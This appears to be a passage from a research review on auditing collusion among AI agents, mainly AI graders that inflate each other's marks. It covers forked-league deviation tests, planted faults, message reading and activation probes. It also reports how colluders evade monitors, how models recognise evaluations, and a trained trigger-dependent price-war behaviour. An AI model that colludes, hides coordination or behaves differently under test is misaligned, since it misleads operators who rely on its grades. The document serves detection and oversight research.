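The same test works for graders. Suppose A and B usually give each other 90, and an expert has graded B's next piece of work at 75. The operator can then:

1. Save everything that A and B can remember, and make two copies of the league.
2. Leave A's grade of 90 alone in one copy. In the other, replace it with 75 and rewrite A's comments to match.
3. Give B the same piece of A's work to grade in both copies, with the same random draws.
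4. Subtract B's grade in the altered copy from its grade in the unaltered one, and divide by the 15 points that A withheld.
5. Let both copies run for several more weeks and compare how A fares overall.

If B grades the same piece of A's work each time, a lower grade can't be due to a change in the work's quality. The comments B receives also need to match the low grade, because B might otherwise react to the mismatch between a low grade and warm praise.

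Step 5 separates enforcement from mild reciprocity. Suppose each extra point A gives adds 0.4 points to its expected penalties, as in the grading version of the market. By giving 75 instead of 90, A avoids 6 points in penalties. If A then returns to leniency and values next week's points at 90% of this week's, B must take away more than 6/0.9, or about 6.7 points, to make honesty unprofitable. B lowering A's grade from 90 to 87 would therefore be reciprocity, while lowering it to 75 would be enforcement.

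B might also lower its grade because it infers from the 75 that the league's standards are stricter than it thought. The operator can check this by having B grade a stranger's work in both copies. The operator can also run a third copy in which another grader gives B the 75. If B marks A down just as much there, it is reacting to the low grade and not to who gave it.

The placebos and controls carry over too. A grader with no memory of past grades should not respond to a forced deviation, while a grader instructed to retaliate should lower its marks in return. To test a change of unit, the operator can ask for marks out of 200. A pair that usually gives 90 out of 100 should now give about 180, so a grader that still gives 90 may just be defaulting to that number.

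Using the same random draws in both copies can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the noise in each grade has a standard deviation of 15 points, and B responds by taking off 10 points. If the noise is independent between copies, the operator needs about 35 pairs of copies for an 80% chance of detecting the response at the 5% level. If it has a correlation of 0.8, about seven pairs are enough.

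The operator can also run a simpler version in the live league. Unlike a forced price cut, which costs a firm money, a harsh grade that the work deserves is what the operator wanted anyway. Without an unaltered copy, the operator would have to make A grade strictly in randomly chosen weeks and compare many of those weeks with ordinary ones.

### Planted faults, hidden names and new partners

The forced harsh grade shows whether B responds to A. If B doesn't, two further tests help explain its leniency. In one, the operator plants the same fault in A's work and in a stranger's. In the other, the operator swaps the names on the two pieces. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

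| Why B is lenient | After A's harsh grade | Planted fault | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is lenient to everyone | No change | Forgives both | Lenient to both |
| It likes A's style | No change | Forgives A more | Favours A's work under any name |
| It shares A's blind spots | No change | Misses both | Favours A's work under any name |
| It wants to protect A | Little change | Forgives A more | Favours whatever has A's name |
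| It is colluding with A | Marks A down | Forgives A more | Favours whatever has A's name |

Planted faults are most useful for ruling out shared error as an explanation. Suppose B catches an unsafe way of storing passwords in 80% of strangers' programs but only 50% of A's. The operator would need about 39 programs from A and 39 from strangers to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The fault should be one that A could plausibly have made, or B may treat it as a trick.

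Swapping names gives the operator more information than hiding them. If the names are hidden, B's grades may change merely because B has less information. Swapping them leaves B with just as much, so the operator can see whether its leniency depends on the name or the work. A colluding grader could defeat this test by recognising A's style, although the judges that Li and colleagues tested could barely identify the answers of models they had taught.

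To test whether B's leniency depends on its history with A, the operator replaces A with a copy that has no memory of B, tells B about the change, and looks at B's first grade. The copy has the same style and blind spots as A, so a drop in B's grade would suggest that the leniency depended on their shared history, which could mean a deal or loyalty to an old partner. If the grade stays high, B may have a habit that doesn't depend on its partner, as with the agents in Cahyono's checking game. The first grade matters most because language models may quickly settle into a new lenient pattern.

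### Screen first, then perturb

Testing every pair in a large league would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to screen them first. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, did this with four simulated power generators that learned to bid by trial and error. They trained the generators in 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, how much the generators' costs varied, and whether the power lines had limited capacity.

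High prices alone could not identify collusion, because a generator behind a congested power line can charge more whatever its rivals do. The screen therefore also measured how stable prices were, whether bids moved together, and whether any generator could immediately earn more by changing its bid. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three versions for closer study, all with limited power lines and prices above the competitive level.

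They then forced one generator to bid for immediate profit. In the two versions with low demand, rivals lowered their bids, the deviating generator's profit fell, and bids later returned to their old levels. In one of these versions, one rival hardly responded and only the other two punished the deviation. In the version with higher demand, the rivals didn't respond this way and the generator kept its gain.

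In another test, the generators took turns choosing whichever bid would earn the most right away. In the low-demand versions, they gained at first but then mostly earned less than before, as one would expect if they had been holding back to avoid a price war. The third version did not show this pattern. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou concluded that its high prices came from the grid and that the other two versions were consistent with tacit collusion.

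They also retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. The punishment disappeared, but the high bids mostly remained. Collusion was therefore probably not the only cause of high prices, even in the two suspicious markets. Similarly, if AI graders gave the same high grades after their memories were wiped, that would not rule out earlier collusion, and ending the collusion might not bring the grades down.

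The evidence of punishment is weaker than in Tran and Yu's audit. The study did not measure how far a generator that never punishes would lower its bid after a rival lowered its own. The generators with little memory can't serve as that comparison, because they could hardly respond to a deviation they didn't remember. During training, part of the learning algorithm could use joint information about the market, which firms training their own software would not have.

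Still, it makes sense to screen first and force deviations afterwards. In the earlier example, where the screen flagged 67 of 1,000 pairs, the operator would need to force deviations in only those 67. The screen missed two of the 20 colluding pairs, so it would be worth testing a few of the unflagged pairs at random as well.

### What the graders write

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it takes much less work than copying a league. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether this reasoning can reveal collusion. They had nine models set prices for 300 rounds at a time. For each model, they compared the influences it mentioned in its reasoning, such as its rival's price, with those that statistical tests found in its behaviour. They counted the reasoning as more faithful when the two matched more closely.

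Faithfulness scores were not a reliable sign of how much a model colluded. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's profits were 98% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and its faithfulness score was 0.68 out of 1. GPT-5's profits were 56% of the way, and its score of 0.94 was the highest of the nine models. Across all nine, the rank correlation between profits and faithfulness was −0.30, which could easily be due to chance. An operator who treated faithful reasoning as a sign of honest behaviour would have trusted GPT-5 the most, even though its profits were more than halfway to the monopoly level.

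The paper's subtitle claims that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion", which is more than these results support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly about cooperating, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from its reasoning alone. None of the six open-source models used cooperative language, and five earned profits below the competitive level. A simple search for such language might have detected collusion fairly well, although it would have missed Mistral 7B, whose profits were slightly above that level. The study measured collusion by profits, so it doesn't show whether any of these models would have punished a price cut.

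Threatening language can also be a false sign of retaliation. In Tran and Yu's experiments, up to 16% of open-weight models' responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, but the models never retaliated.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared words with actions more directly. Groups of agents shared out work, such as software tasks or hospital transfers, to earn the highest total reward. Two of the agents also had a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. They then defined

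coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

If the others each missed out on 3 points and the pair each missed out on 1, the pair's advantage would be 2 points. Separately, another language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

When the pair was told to put its own reward first, the private channel raised the pair's advantage in 15 of 19 models. It also raised the collusion rating by at least a point in 15 of 19. But models with more suspicious messages did not tend to gain more, and the correlation between the two measures was −0.14. Some agents planned to collude but then often acted honestly, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". This could happen because the agents coordinated poorly or because no available action would carry out the plan.

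When pairs were not told to favour themselves, they gained an advantage in 11 of 19 models, but the rating rose by at least a point in only two. The pairs may have colluded while leaving little trace in their messages, but 11 of 19 is weak evidence of this, because about half the models would show an increase by chance if the private channel made no difference. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could have helped them even if they weren't trying to hide anything.

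Graders' messages are best treated as leads. If A writes to B, "let's be generous with each other", the operator has good reason to run a forced deviation on that pair, but not to conclude that their grades are inflated. Private notes are worth reading too, because only nine of the 45 pairs in Cahyono's checking game had agreed openly. Reading messages may also deter collusion, since Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced it.

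### What the graders compute

Some researchers instead examine a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer the vote.

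The probe scores each agent, and the monitor has to combine the scores without information about which agents are colluding. One method uses the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a committee with exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best in every setting.

They then tried the probes on a game of blackjack in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the conversations with some examples to guide it, caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. (Picking the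 best method for each model after seeing the results makes the probes look somewhat better than they would in use.)

All those colluders were following instructions, but tacit collusion arises without any. The probes worked only partly when Rose and colleagues tried them on collusion that had emerged this way. In one of these settings, agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Reading messages would be almost useless there, so a reliable probe would be especially valuable.

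Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that the probes had mostly learned to detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to follow it, which likely explains the difficulty. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell the refusers from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe trained to separate the two groups scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from what the agents had read.

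The decision to join does leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same invitation and chosen freely whether to join. It scored 0.73 without the instruction. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 45% of attempts in the main committee test. If 2% of groups colluded, about half of its flags would be correct.

The most relevant test for mutual grading used episodes from Shi and colleagues' checking game. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on these, no better than guessing, while a program that only counted words in the messages scored 0.89. They had not retrained the probe for the game, so retraining might improve it. For now, an operator would learn more from reading those agents' messages than from probing their activations. Probes also need access to a model's internals, so an operator can't use them on graders rented from another company.

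### What the tests can miss

The forced deviation needs about as many model calls as the run it tests, because both copies have to continue. Tran and Yu's whole study used about 1,000 GPU hours for the models they ran themselves, plus about $245 in OpenAI fees. A league with long tasks would cost much more, although the operator can reuse the models' existing work. The operator also has to be able to copy the graders' memories. If that is impossible, the operator can build a replica of the league or compare many similar pairs, but the results will be noisier.

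A more worrying problem is that graders may recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute recently found that a leading model very often considered whether it might be in an evaluation. If both copies of a league look like a test, B may grade honestly in both, and the operator will see no response. If only the altered copy looks strange, B may react to the strangeness rather than to A's grade.

Mohsin and Rahman measured a related effect by telling agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity. The share of collusion attempts the monitor caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. Those agents were following instructions to hide, so the figures don't show how often graders would hide on their own. An operator can make tests harder to recognise by using real work from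 the league, keeping the forced grades within the usual range, and spreading them over ordinary weeks.

Even a grader that doesn't suspect a test may retaliate only under conditions the test doesn't create. B might retaliate only after three harsh grades in a row, or only when its place in the league is at risk. The operator should vary the size, length and timing of the deviations to cover more of these conditions. Suppose B retaliates in 10% of situations and the operator tests 20 at random. If one retaliation is enough to reveal the collusion, the chance of missing it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If B retaliates in only 1% of situations, the chance is 82%, and the operator would need about 300 tests to reduce it to 5%.

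One of Tran and Yu's experiments shows that this can happen with language models. They taught a model to wage price wars by replacing some of its training responses with very low prices. In three of four training runs, the model waged a price war only in situations like those where it had learned to, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. At the higher price where it normally settled with its copy, it matched a cut just once. An auditor who tested only at that price would not have discovered that the model could wage a price war.
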